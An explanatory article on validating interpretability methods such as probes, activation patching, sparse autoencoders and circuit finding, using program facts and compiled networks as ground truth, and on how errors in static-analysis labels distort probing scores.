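# Programs as ground-truth testbeds for validating interpretability methods

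## Interpretability methods, program facts and two meanings of ground truth

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained neural network represents about its input and by which steps it arrives at an output. Training produces those steps by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, so developers end up with a working procedure that they did not design and cannot read. Researchers have built tools for reading it, but checking whether the tools give right answers is harder. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticize the field for often mistaking hypotheses for conclusions, and they cite interpretations that looked convincing until someone checked them. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, attribute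 part of the problem to the absence of ground truth, meaning an answer known independently of the method under test.

Computer programs can provide ground truth about the program itself or about a network built to run it. The text of a program has an exact meaning, so ordinary software can compute facts about it, and researchers can then test whether a language model that reads the program represents those facts. Researchers can also construct a network that runs a chosen program, so they know the right answer about the network before they apply any interpretability tool. One small program is enough to show the difference between these two kinds of ground truth.

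### A five-line program

```
1  x = 10
2  total = 0
3  for n in [x * x for x in (1, 2)]:
4      total = total + n
5  print(total + x)
```

This Python program prints 15. The list comprehension in brackets on line 3 squares 1 and 2 to produce the list `[1, 4]`. On each pass of the loop, line 4 reassigns `total` by adding the next number from that list. Line 5 then adds the 10 from line 1.

A parser turns the program's text into a syntax tree with four top-level branches: two assignments, a loop and a call to `print`. The addition on line 4 is inside the loop's branch. The types are also easy to determine. Every number is an integer, so `x`, `n` and `total` are integers and the comprehension is a list of integers.

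The scope of a variable is the part of a program where its name refers to it. Under the rules in the Python documentation's *Execution model*, a name refers to its binding in the nearest enclosing scope that has one. The comprehension has its own scope, so its `x` is a separate variable with the same name, which programmers say shadows the outer `x`. The inner `x` takes the values 1 and 2 and exists only inside the comprehension, so the outer `x` stays at 10. *List comprehension variable used in enclosing scope*, a warning page from the static analyser CodeQL, explains that in Python 2 the inner variable leaked into the enclosing scope. Under those rules, `x` would equal 2 at line 5, and the program would print 7.

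Control flow is the order in which lines can run. Here, execution can go from line 3 to line 4 and back, or from line 3 to line 5 once the list is used up. Data flow describes which assignments can supply the value read at a given point. The `x` on line 5 can only come from line 1. The `total` read on line 4 comes from line 2 on the first pass and from line 4 on the second. The `total` on line 5 always comes from line 4 in this program, but a cautious analyser also lists line 2 because a loop may in general run zero times.

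All of that is static analysis, which derives facts about a program from its text without running it. An execution trace, by contrast, comes from running the program. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) defines it as the sequence of states that a program passes through on a given input. The five lines above produce this trace:

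| Line just run | outer `x` | `n` | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | |
| 2 | 10 | | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 (list used up) | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 (prints 15) | 10 | 4 | 5 |

Every item in this section is a program fact, something true of a program's text or of one of its runs. Analysers sometimes make mistakes when they derive such facts from real code, but anyone can check the facts by hand for a five-line program.

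### What a transformer does with the text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of them, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

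Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added, and later layers can get earlier layers' results only by reading it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can write to different parts of it without interfering with each other. The numbers a network computes while processing an input, including the residual stream, are called its activations.

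The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions, and each layer runs several of them in parallel. A head at a given position scores that position and the earlier ones for relevance, takes a weighted average of what it reads there, and adds a transformed version of that average to its own position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

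Suppose a model is given the five-line program and must predict what it prints. For the answer to depend on the 10 on line 1, information about that 10 must reach the end of the text. An attention head at the final `x` could fetch it from the `x` on line 1, but it could also attend to the `x` inside the brackets, which is closer and looks identical. Python's scope rules determine which `x` is correct, but the architecture doesn't enforce them, so the model must learn either the rules or something that gives the same result often enough.

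### What each method would claim about the model

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formalises the set-up, in which the model stays fixed. The researcher runs many programs through the model, saves the activations at some layer, pairs them with labels from an analyser or a trace, and measures the probe's accuracy on programs it wasn't trained on. At the last `x` of the example, the label might be "bound on line 1"; after the loop, it might be "`total` is 5". High accuracy supports the claim that the activations contain the label in a form this probe can extract.

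Some of that accuracy may come from the probe memorising labels. One control is to train the probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only get right by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones would have a selectivity of 5 points, which is weak evidence that the model represents the labelled property.

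Even a perfect and selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the input 1, 2, 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read i + j from the first unit without error, but changing that unit's value from 3 to 1,000 would leave the output at 6.

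Attribution methods ask how much each part contributed. The simplest version removes or alters a piece of the input and records the change in the output. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, starts from a neutral baseline b, such as an all-zero input, and moves in a straight line to the real input x:

score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of the output with respect to input i along that line

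The scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at b, a property called completeness. A high score for the `10` on line 1 would suggest that this token contributes a lot to the model's confidence in "15".

An integrated gradients score supports a causal claim, unlike the probe's result, but a limited one. In another of Geiger and colleagues' small networks, the inputs are 3, 4, 5 and 2. One unit adds the first pair, another adds the second pair, and the output is their sum, 14. Both units hold 7 and receive a score of 7, though they add different inputs. A single number per component cannot show what the component computes, though Geiger and colleagues do not call this a flaw in integrated gradients.

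An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, directly tests a claim about what an activation represents. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from the second run into the first, and checks the first run's output. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. If some location holds the sum of the first two, then copying its activation from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3 should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the corresponding result should hold for every other pair of inputs.

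The running example allows a sharper test than one might expect. Take a second program that differs only in having `x = 20` on line 1 and `(1, 3)` on line 3. Its loop total is 10 and it prints 30. Assuming the model answers both programs correctly, copying one activation from the second run into the first could produce several outcomes:

| Output after the copy | What it suggests about the copied activation |
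|---|---|
| 15 | it carries nothing that the answer depends on at that point |
| 20 | it carries `total` |
| 25 | it carries the outer `x` |
| 30 | it carries the finished sum, or both parts of it |

The purpose of the copy also depends on its direction. Rai and colleagues describe copying from an altered input into the original run as a search for components that the behaviour needs. Copying in the other direction is a way to search for components that are enough to restore the behaviour.

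Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not require a hypothesis about which quantity to look for. They were developed because a model's activations seem to encode more features than they have dimensions, so single neurons respond to unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that converts an activation into a much longer vector, nearly all zeros, and then reconstructs the original from it. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the absolute values of the long vector's entries. The second penalty keeps most entries at zero. A person or another language model then names each entry by looking at the texts on which it is most active. An entry that is active on `total` in the example, and on similar variables elsewhere, might be named "running sum in a loop".

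That claim can be wrong in two ways. The feature may respond to the word "total", which would make its name wrong. Or the name may be accurate but the model may not use the feature, because SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activation regardless of how the model uses it afterwards. To address this second problem, some researchers train SAEs to preserve the model's output instead.

The most ambitious claim is that a particular circuit performs a particular task. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, whose nodes are heads, layers or SAE features. Elhage and colleagues describe a well-known small circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated text. The first head marks each token with the one before it. When a token reappears, the second head finds the token that followed it earlier and makes that token a more likely prediction. For the five-line program, a circuit might include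 a head that carries the 10 from line 1 to line 5, the layers that handle the squares, and a place where the two are combined. Sharkey and colleagues give the usual tests: the circuit should behave like the full network on the task (faithfulness), contain no unnecessary parts (minimality), and include every part that matters (completeness).

### True of the program, computed by the model

A model variable is a quantity that the network computes and uses to produce its output. A program fact, such as the outer `x` being 10 on line 5, holds whether or not any network reads the program. A label from an analyser or interpreter is therefore ground truth about the program, and inferring from it that the network computes and uses the same quantity can be wrong.

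A model can match the analyser's answers without working out the program facts behind them. A variable called `total` is an integer in most programs, so a model could get its type right from the name alone, without using any assignment. It could answer the scope question from position. An `x` at the bottom of a short script usually refers to the same variable as the `x` at the top, so a model that relied on this pattern would match the analyser on line 5 even if it had learned nothing about comprehensions.

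Code models seem to rely heavily on names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) consistently renamed local variables without changing the structure or behaviour of programs. A model that relied only on what programs do would be unaffected, but the tested models depended on informative names. The paper notes that its results do not directly identify an internal mechanism. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which random and misleading names both hurt code search and the detection of duplicated code, and misleading names were often worse. These findings don't show that models only ever guess from names, but they do mean that agreement between a model and an analyser on ordinary, well-named code is weak evidence that the model has done the analysis.

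Another possibility is what Jin and Rinard call the syntactic record hypothesis. The activations might hold little more than a transcript of the program, and the probe, trained on thousands of labelled traces, might have learned to execute that transcript. In that case, the probe would compute the value 5 from the transcript.

A network trained on answers from a known algorithm may not follow that algorithm itself. In an example from outside programming, Geiger and colleagues trained two kinds of network on logic puzzles in English, with all the answers generated by one fully specified algorithm. A network based on the language model BERT got about 88% right on the hard test, and an older recurrent design got about 46%. The researchers had to intervene on the networks' activations to find that the BERT-based network partly followed the algorithm's structure and the recurrent one did not.

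Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They separate ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about what influences the model's prediction, "regardless of whether the model has learned the correct underlying relationships". They pursue the second by altering parts of the input and measuring the change in output. Programs suit this approach well because one can change a `10` to a `20` and still have a normal program. But such edits show only which parts of the input matter, and two networks could respond identically to every edit while working differently inside.

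To get ground truth about a network's internal mechanism, researchers need a network whose mechanism someone fixed in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights, while other researchers train a network under constraints that force it to follow a chosen algorithm. So far, only in such models can researchers check a method's account of the mechanism against a known answer.

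### Four outcomes, and how to score them

When a method looks for a variable in a model, the variable is either present or absent, and the method either reports it or does not.

| Model has and uses the variable | Method reports it | Name of the outcome | With labels from the program only | With a model built to run a known algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true positive | looks the same as a false positive | checkable |
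| no | yes | false positive | looks the same as a true positive | checkable |
| yes | no | false negative | looks the same as a true negative | checkable |
| no | no | true negative | looks the same as a false negative | checkable |

A researcher can use program labels to check whether the reported content is correct, for example whether a probe that reads `total` as 5 has the right number, but not to determine which row the case belongs to. The model's behaviour can provide a little more evidence. If its answers follow the value of the outer `x` through every edit, information about `x` must pass through the network, and a method that finds no trace of it anywhere has missed something. This does not show that the model keeps `x` as a separate quantity.

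Where the true answer is available, three measures recur. Imagine a model built to run a known program, with eight connections under consideration, three of which belong to the true circuit. A circuit-finding method gives each connection a score:

| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the true circuit? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

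Precision is the share of reported connections that are real, and recall is the share of real connections that the method reports. Both depend on the score threshold for reporting a connection. With a threshold of 0.6, the method reports three connections, two of them real, so precision and recall are both 2/3. With a threshold of 0.35, it reports five, including all three real ones, so recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 3/5.

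AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a cutoff score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Here, three true connections and five false ones make 15 pairs. The true connection at 0.9 scores higher than all five false ones, the one at 0.7 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than three. That is 12 of the 15 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

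AUROC can make a method look more accurate than it is in a large network. If the example had 95 more false connections, all scoring below 0.1, true connections would outscore false ones in 297 of 300 pairs and AUROC would rise to 0.99. Two of the five connections scoring above 0.35 would still be wrong.

Researchers also compute these measures against program labels, but the scores then measure only agreement with the program analyser. A probe that detects shadowed variables with a precision of 0.95 agrees with the analyser in 95 of every 100 cases it flags. The precision score doesn't measure how many of those cases involve a variable that the model uses.

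## How program analysis produces labels, and how often they are wrong

A probing study may need labels for a hundred thousand programs, too many to label by hand, so researchers run analysers over the code and treat the output as the right answer. Some of this output is exact and some is approximate, depending on how the analyser computes it.

### Syntax, scope and types

Syntax labels are the most reliable kind. A parser produces them by applying the language's grammar to the program's text and returning a syntax tree. Parsing requires only the text, so it always gives an answer, and the answer is correct as long as the researcher has picked the right version of the language.

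Scope labels come from name resolution, which is mostly arithmetic with sets. To find the names that a nested function takes from outside, the textbook rule collects every name the function uses and removes every name it binds as a parameter or by assignment. *PastaLean* (2026), which describes a translator from Python into the proof language Lean, lists corrections that Python requires. One of its examples, slightly shortened, is:

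```
def counter():
    count = 0
    def bump(k):
        nonlocal count
        count += k
    bump(5)
    return count
```

The inner function `bump` uses and binds both `k` and `count`, but it takes `count` from outside because `nonlocal` makes it the outer variable. The textbook rule mislabels `count` as local because `bump` binds it. Comprehensions need a separate correction because their variables don't come from outside. With the full set of rules, scope labels are nearly exact too, except in rare cases such as programs that build code as text and then run it.

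Types are harder to label because a type checker relies on annotations that programmers wrote, and Python programmers seldom write any. *Getting Python Types Right with RightTyper* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2025) cites a survey of almost ten thousand popular projects in which only 7% used any annotations. Most Python type labels therefore have to come from type inference, which works out types from the rest of the code.

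The inference engine in *PastaLean* starts with every variable marked "unknown" and goes through the statements, collecting evidence from assignments and from uses such as `p.split()`, which suggests that `p` is a string. When two pieces of evidence concern the same variable, the engine joins them into the narrowest type that covers both. For example, an integer and a float join to a float, while an integer and a string join to `Any`, which permits everything. The engine repeats its passes until nothing changes or it reaches a fixed limit.

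Venkatesh (2026), in *Advances in Python Call-Graph Construction and Type Inference*, gives an example like the following, which causes trouble for this kind of labelling:

```
1  def echo(value):
2      copy = value
3      return copy
4
5  answer = echo("ten")
6  answer = echo(10)
```

The variable `answer` is a string after line 5 and an integer after line 6, so a type label must apply to a variable at a specific position in the program. Inside the function, Venkatesh would label `value` and `copy` "integer or string", the union of their types across both calls. The joining rule above would label them `Any`. Both labels are defensible, but a probe trained on one convention would score lower when tested against the other.

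### Reaching definitions on a short loop

Data-flow labels require a control-flow graph, which has an arrow from each line to every line that could run next. Take a loop that finds the largest number in a list, or 0 if no number is positive:

```
1  best = 0
2  for n in items:
3      if n > best:
4          best = n
5  print(best)
```

The arrows run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and 5, from 3 to 2 and 4, and from 4 to 2.

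An algorithm called reaching definitions finds the assignments that could have supplied the `best` on line 5. It keeps two sets for every line, holding the assignments that may still be in force before and after the line runs:

before(line) = everything in after(p), for each line p with an arrow to this line

after(line) = before(line), minus the assignments this line overwrites, plus the one it makes

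D1 is the assignment to `best` on line 1, and D4 is the one on line 4. All sets start empty, and the algorithm goes through the lines in order.

| Line | Before, pass 1 | After, pass 1 | Before, pass 2 | After, pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | D1 | none | D1 |
| 2 | D1 | D1 | D1, D4 | D1, D4 |
| 3 | D1 | D1 | D1, D4 | D1, D4 |
| 4 | D1 | D4 | D1, D4 | D4 |
| 5 | D1 | D1 | D1, D4 | D1, D4 |

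On the first pass, the arrow from line 4 back to line 2 adds nothing, because the algorithm hasn't processed line 4 yet. On the second pass, D4 spreads along that arrow and reaches lines 3, 4 and 5. A third pass changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. It always stops, because the sets only grow and a program has finitely many assignments. The resulting label for line 5 is that the value of `best` may come from line 1 or line 4.

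The same graph yields control dependence. *CoRe* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a line as control-dependent on a condition if one branch always leads to the line and another may skip it. Line 4 is control-dependent on line 3, while line 5 has no control dependence. *CoRe* also labels information flow, which includes influence through conditions. If a program sets `y` to 0 when `x` is 0 and to 1 otherwise, it never copies `x` into `y`, but the value of `y` still reveals whether `x` was 0. That pair is a negative example for data dependence and a positive one for information flow, so a probe's score can depend on which definition the researcher uses.

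### May facts, must facts and traces

Reaching definitions analysis assumes that execution can follow any arrow. If `items` held only negative numbers, line 4 would never run, but the label would still list it as a possible source for line 5. Such a label is a may fact, which holds on at least one path through the graph. A must fact, such as `best` having a value by the time line 5 runs, holds on every path.

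Better software can narrow this gap but can't close it. Xie and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which rules out any algorithm that answers a nontrivial question about program behaviour correctly for every program. To see why, suppose we insert two lines before the `print`: a call to an arbitrary program `p()`, and then `best = 7`. The 7 can reach the `print` only if `p()` finishes. An analyser that always got this right could therefore decide whether any program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

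Analysers err in one direction or the other. An over-approximating analyser reports everything that might hold, so its negative labels are reliable but some of its positive labels are wrong. An under-approximating analyser reports only what it can establish, so its errors are in the negative labels. A probe needs both positive and negative labels, so either kind of error affects it.

Aliasing, where two names refer to the same object, makes both kinds of error more common:

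```
1  a = [1]
2  b = a
3  b.append(2)
4  print(a)
```

Line 4 prints `[1, 2]` because `a` and `b` are the same list. An analyser that only tracks names will report that the output depends on line 1 alone, because the program assigns to `a` only once. A more cautious analyser, which assumes that any two lists might be the same, would catch this case but also report false dependencies between unrelated lists.

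Dynamic typing has a similar effect on type labels. *PastaLean* discusses a function that returns a list of words if its input contains a space or a comma, and a count otherwise. The label "list or integer" is correct for the function but too broad for any single call. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger describe an `add` function that a program calls once with two numbers and once with two strings. Labelling each argument "float or string" covers both calls but also allows adding a float to a string, which crashes.

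An execution trace is exact for its input, under the rules the interpreter follows. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived traces from formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each step does. When they swapped the meanings of operators, so that `+` subtracted, the same program text had a different correct trace.

Runs may cover only part of a program. In the machine-generated programs of Thimmaiah and colleagues, the median nesting depth was seven for conditionals and six for loops, but the runs entered only two levels of conditionals and one level of loops, so the deepest code in a typical program never ran. For the `best` loop, a single run on the list `[4]` proves that line 4 can supply the printed value, but a run on `[-3]` can't rule it out.

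### How well the labels hold up

*TypeEvalPy* (2023) is a benchmark for Python type inference, with 154 short programs, 845 type labels and 18 categories such as decorators, generators and imports. People wrote the programs and curated the labels by hand. Venkatesh reports how many of the 845 labels each tool matched exactly:

| Tool | Approach | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| HeaderGen | static analysis | 564 |
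| Jedi | static analysis | 415 |
| Pyright | static analysis | 405 |
| HiTyper-DL | static analysis plus a neural network | 369 |
| Scalpel | static analysis | 193 |
| Type4Py | neural network | 157 |

Newer checkers have not done much better. *PastaLean* reran several on a version with 850 labels. Its own engine matched 607 of them, the recent checker pyrefly matched 411, and the widely used mypy matched 205.

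These numbers overstate how often the tools are wrong, because they count a missing answer as a miss along with a wrong type. Mypy scores low largely because it reports a type only where someone wrote one or where it follows directly. In a probing dataset, missing labels do less harm than wrong ones, but they skew the sample. On a larger, automatically generated version of the benchmark, Pyright recovered 14,110 of 17,998 return types and 28 of 896 parameter types. A researcher who used Pyright to label similar code would be testing a model on return values and variables, and hardly at all on parameters.

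Outright errors are common too. By Venkatesh's count, HeaderGen, the best tool in the table, reported at least one wrong type in 99 of 154 programs.

The hand-made labels also contained errors, even though the benchmark's programs are only a few lines long. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger ran the programs, recorded the types that occurred, and found a number of disagreements with the official labels. All of the disagreements came from mistakes in the benchmark, and its maintainers accepted the corrections.

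The most carefully made dependency labels are probably those in *CoRe*, which Xie and colleagues built to test language models. It has 12,553 tasks from 180 programs in C/C++, Java and Python. A typical task is to determine whether one variable or line depends on another. The answer is yes for 5,798 tasks and no for 6,755.

The researchers first tried to label the programs automatically. Most existing analysers work on the intermediate code that a compiler produces, which doesn't correspond neatly to variables in the source, and the researchers knew of no practical Python analyser that was accurate enough. They wrote a tool to draft the labels, and two of them checked each function, with a third settling disagreements. Checking took about 37 minutes per person per function, or roughly 220 hours in total for two people. To keep the task manageable, they chose functions of 21 to 100 lines that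 call only library code.

The two annotators agreed 87.5% of the time, and a third person resolved the conflicts. Their disagreement on one case in eight suggests that dependencies in ordinary functions are hard even for experts to identify, but it is not the error rate of the final labels. Because both annotators started from the same draft, they may have overlooked some of the same mistakes.

### Which token, and which negatives

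Even a correct label has to be assigned to specific tokens. *TokDrift* (2025) notes that models split text according to how often character sequences occur, and that these splits often don't match the programming language's grammar. A name like `max_count` might become three tokens, and the researcher has to decide which one carries the label. The splits also affect the model's predictions. In the same study, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct changed its prediction in 6.09% of cases when the tokens changed but the code's behaviour did not, and in up to 60% under one rewriting rule.

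Position matters even more because a language model reads from left to right. At the first `total` in `total = total + n`, the model hasn't yet read what the program is about to add. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* measured the effect for variable roles, which are recurring jobs such as accumulating a sum. Its probes compared an original program with an edited version in which the variable had lost its role, and had to give the original the higher score. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across five models, probes at one layer gave these results:

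| Where the probe reads the activation | Share of pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| at the variable's own name | 0.495–0.594 |
| at the end of the statement | 0.790–0.915 |
| at a copy of the name inserted after the statement | 0.856–0.920 |

A researcher who had only looked at the first position would have concluded that the models barely represent roles.

*TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) avoids analyser errors by generating random programs whose types are known in advance, but it still had a problem with where the probe read those types. The probe reads them at a special marker where the model fills in missing code. In the first set-up for CodeLlama, the software split this marker into four ordinary tokens. Fixing the bug raised the probe's accuracy without any change to the model or the labels.

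The other practical choice is which variables to use as negatives. Static rules for variable roles match particular patterns, so they can miss a variable that has a role in a form they don't cover. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* found at least one role for 1,737,758 of 3,525,530 variables, and had people check a sample of 660. It uses variables without a given role's label as negatives for that role, and acknowledges that these include any cases the rules missed.

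These missed cases matter more when the property is common. Suppose the rules find 80% of the true cases and produce no false positives. If 20 of 100 variables have the property, the rules miss 4, or about 5% of the 84 unlabelled variables. If 60 of 100 have it, the rules miss 12 of the 52 unlabelled variables, or 23%. *CoRe* avoids this problem because its annotators marked irrelevant variables explicitly, but the ones they chose appear before the target or in the same loop.

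### What a 10% label error does to a score

Suppose an analyser gets 10% of its yes-or-no labels wrong, at random. A method that is always right will disagree with the analyser on exactly those cases, so its measured accuracy will be 90%. More generally, for a method with true accuracy a and a label error rate e:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term covers cases where the method's wrong answer matches a wrong label. When e is 10%, a method that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, so a true gap of 5 points becomes a measured gap of 4.

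Label errors can distort scores far more when a property is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 variables really shadow another variable, and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong. The analyser then labels 45 of the true cases and 95 of the others as shadowing, 140 in all. A perfect method reports the 50 real cases. Measured against these labels, its accuracy is 90% and its precision is 45/50, also 90%, but its recall is only 45/140, or 32%, so it appears to miss about two thirds of the cases even though it found them all.

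All of this assumes that the errors are random, but analyser errors usually aren't. An analyser that ignores aliasing makes the same mistake every time two names refer to the same list. A probe trained on its labels can learn that mistake. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the probe can then score above 90% on the test set, because the test labels contain the same mistake. A probe that scores 97% on such labels must be reproducing some of the analyser's errors.

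## Probing pretrained code models for syntax and types

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned more than what the model represents. For example, under the syntactic record hypothesis, activations that carry only the program text could still support an accurate type probe if the probe had learned type inference from its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

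The objection is stronger for code than for English. A parser computes syntax labels from program text by fixed rules, so a probe always has a definite procedure to learn, whereas no exact rules determine the part of speech of every English word.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang responded by training the same kind of probe on a second task that the model cannot have learned. For English parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual 45 and used that tag for the word in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its tag. A version for code might assign the type "list of strings" to every variable called `total` and "float" to every `count`.

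Every occurrence of a word has to get the same random label. If each occurrence got a fresh one, nothing learned in training would help on new text, and all probes would score at chance, however good they were at memorising.

Hewitt and Liang tried several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Selectivity is again the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

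| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| one much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large one also learned 92.8% of the made-up tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, which researchers commonly used to restrain probes, did not fix this.

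Selectivity also changed a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), which would suggest that the first represents parts of speech better, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the probe uses word identity, which is easier to detect in the first layer.

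### What selectivity leaves open

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents this formula and treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but Hewitt and Liang's own results give reason for caution. They passed ELMo's word vectors, which ignore context, through a network with random weights. A linear probe on that network reached 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6, although the network had learned nothing about how words combine. A selectivity in the twenties is therefore weak evidence of learned processing unless an untrained network scores much lower.

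Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction behind control tasks. They measured what activations R reveal about a label T by mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the activations. A network computes its activations from the sentence alone, so they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is a mild assumption, the activations contain exactly as much. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the label or the probe learned the task, and researchers should use the most accurate probe available.

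The argument applies directly to programs. The text of the five-line example determines which `x` the last line refers to, so the information is present in any network that gives different programs different activations, trained or not. A probing result can therefore only show how easily a given kind of probe can extract the fact from a given place in the network. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction may be what people want to measure, but they knew of no good definition of it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring it by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations.

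Results in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) cast doubt on the premise that only the probe can learn random labels. The paper's prompting-based probe learned 74.48% of the random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap, the probe's selectivity, would make it the worst in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The model itself probably helps, because activations that make words easy to identify also make a random label for each word easier to learn.

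A control also rules out only the shortcut it reproduces. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position. A control that assigned each word a random label would have missed this shortcut. The researchers instead shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes at the layers they focused on still beat that control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. For program labels, controls should cover shortcuts such as informative names and the way a value is written. For run-time values, researchers can also change what the operators mean.

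### AST-Probe and the syntax tree

*AST-Probe* (2022) tried to recover a program's whole syntax tree from the activations of pretrained models. It looked for a syntactic subspace, a small set of directions in the activation vectors that is enough to rebuild the tree. The probe projects each token's vector onto those directions, then predicts three lists, d, c and u. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, d estimates the height of their lowest shared node in the tree, and c gives that node's label. The list u gives labels that belong to single tokens.

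In `a * b + c`, the lowest node shared by `*` and `b` is the product, and the lowest one shared by `b` and `+` is the sum, which is higher in the tree. Splitting the expression where d is largest separates `a * b` from `+ c`, and repeating this within each piece rebuilds the tree. The labels in c then identify the outer node as a sum and the inner one as a product.

The paper concluded that pretrained models encode the syntax tree in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the activations themselves, and that the middle layers hold most of it. Later work has raised doubts about these findings. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) used a method without a trained classifier and found that code models encode syntax non-linearly, with only weak relations between keywords and identifiers. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, trained linear probes to predict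 the type of syntax node each token belongs to. The pattern of accuracy across layers was nearly the reverse of a middle-layer peak. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 36 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and then recovered.

Both patterns could be real, because the tasks differ. The token `for` nearly always belongs to a loop, so a probe can often identify a node type from the token alone. Rebuilding a tree also requires knowing how tokens group together. Early layers may therefore score high because token identity is easiest to read there, as in ELMo. Yin and colleagues relied on a linear probe being too simple to learn the task itself, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still learned 71.2% of its random tags.

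### Types in Java and Python

Gorgone and Carcassi designed TypeProbe so that some of these shortcuts would be unavailable. They generated 90,000 programs in each of three forms: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. The three sets implement the same programs, but each has its own random names and literal values, so matching examples never share either. Here is an untyped Python program modelled on theirs, with a question mark for the gap:

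```
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

k = ["red", "blue"]
y = f_?(k)
```

Only `f_b` accepts a list, so type compatibility determines the answer. Both models, SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion), can fill gaps in text. They process the text on both sides of the gap, including the argument `k`, before they reach the marker where they must fill in the function name. A separate linear probe for each layer takes the activation at that marker as input.

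The three tasks are to predict which of the two functions belongs in the gap (here `f_b`), the type of the argument (here a list of strings) and the type of the result (here an integer). Both type tasks have eight possible answers: strings, booleans, integers, floats and lists of each.

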